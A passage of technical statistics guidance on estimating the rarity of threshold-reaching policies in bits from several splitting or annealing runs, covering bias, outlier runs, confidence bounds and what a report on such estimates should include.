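The figure of 49.1 estimates the log-rarity itself and would approach the true value with enough runs. The figure of 51.0 describes how rare the policies look in an average run of this size, and adding runs doesn't correct its bias, as with the robot. Splitting that replaces only the worst particle is an exception, because under ideal conditions its step count gives an unbiased estimate of the log-rarity in bits. For backward annealing runs, the weights w estimate 1/Z(β), so one should average them before taking the logarithm.

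Run 4 belongs in the average, because discarding it as an outlier would bias the average and raise the estimate to 52.0 bits. It may be the only run that found an important cluster, so the next step is to check whether its policies behave differently from those from the other runs.

More runs of the same size may not help much. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues combined 25 runs of each estimator and found that this made little difference unless the individual runs were already accurate to within about 10 nats. They recommend a few accurate runs over many poor ones.

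A fair summary of the example is an estimate of 49.1 bits, with individual runs from 47.0 to 52.4 and a 95% upper bound of 53.5, which is the estimate plus the margin of 4.3. The other rule, the highest run plus 0.9 bits, would give an upper bound of 53.3, but the user has to choose a rule before seeing the results. If none of the 5,000 initial draws was strong, the 95% lower bound is only 10.7 bits. The usual standard error would be 86% of the average probability, but it is unreliable when one run supplies most of the total.

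The report should also state the reference distribution, the threshold, the number of test episodes behind each score, and how many runs lost all their particles. Those runs count as estimates of zero, so adding five of them to the five in the table would halve the average probability and raise the estimate to 50.1 bits.
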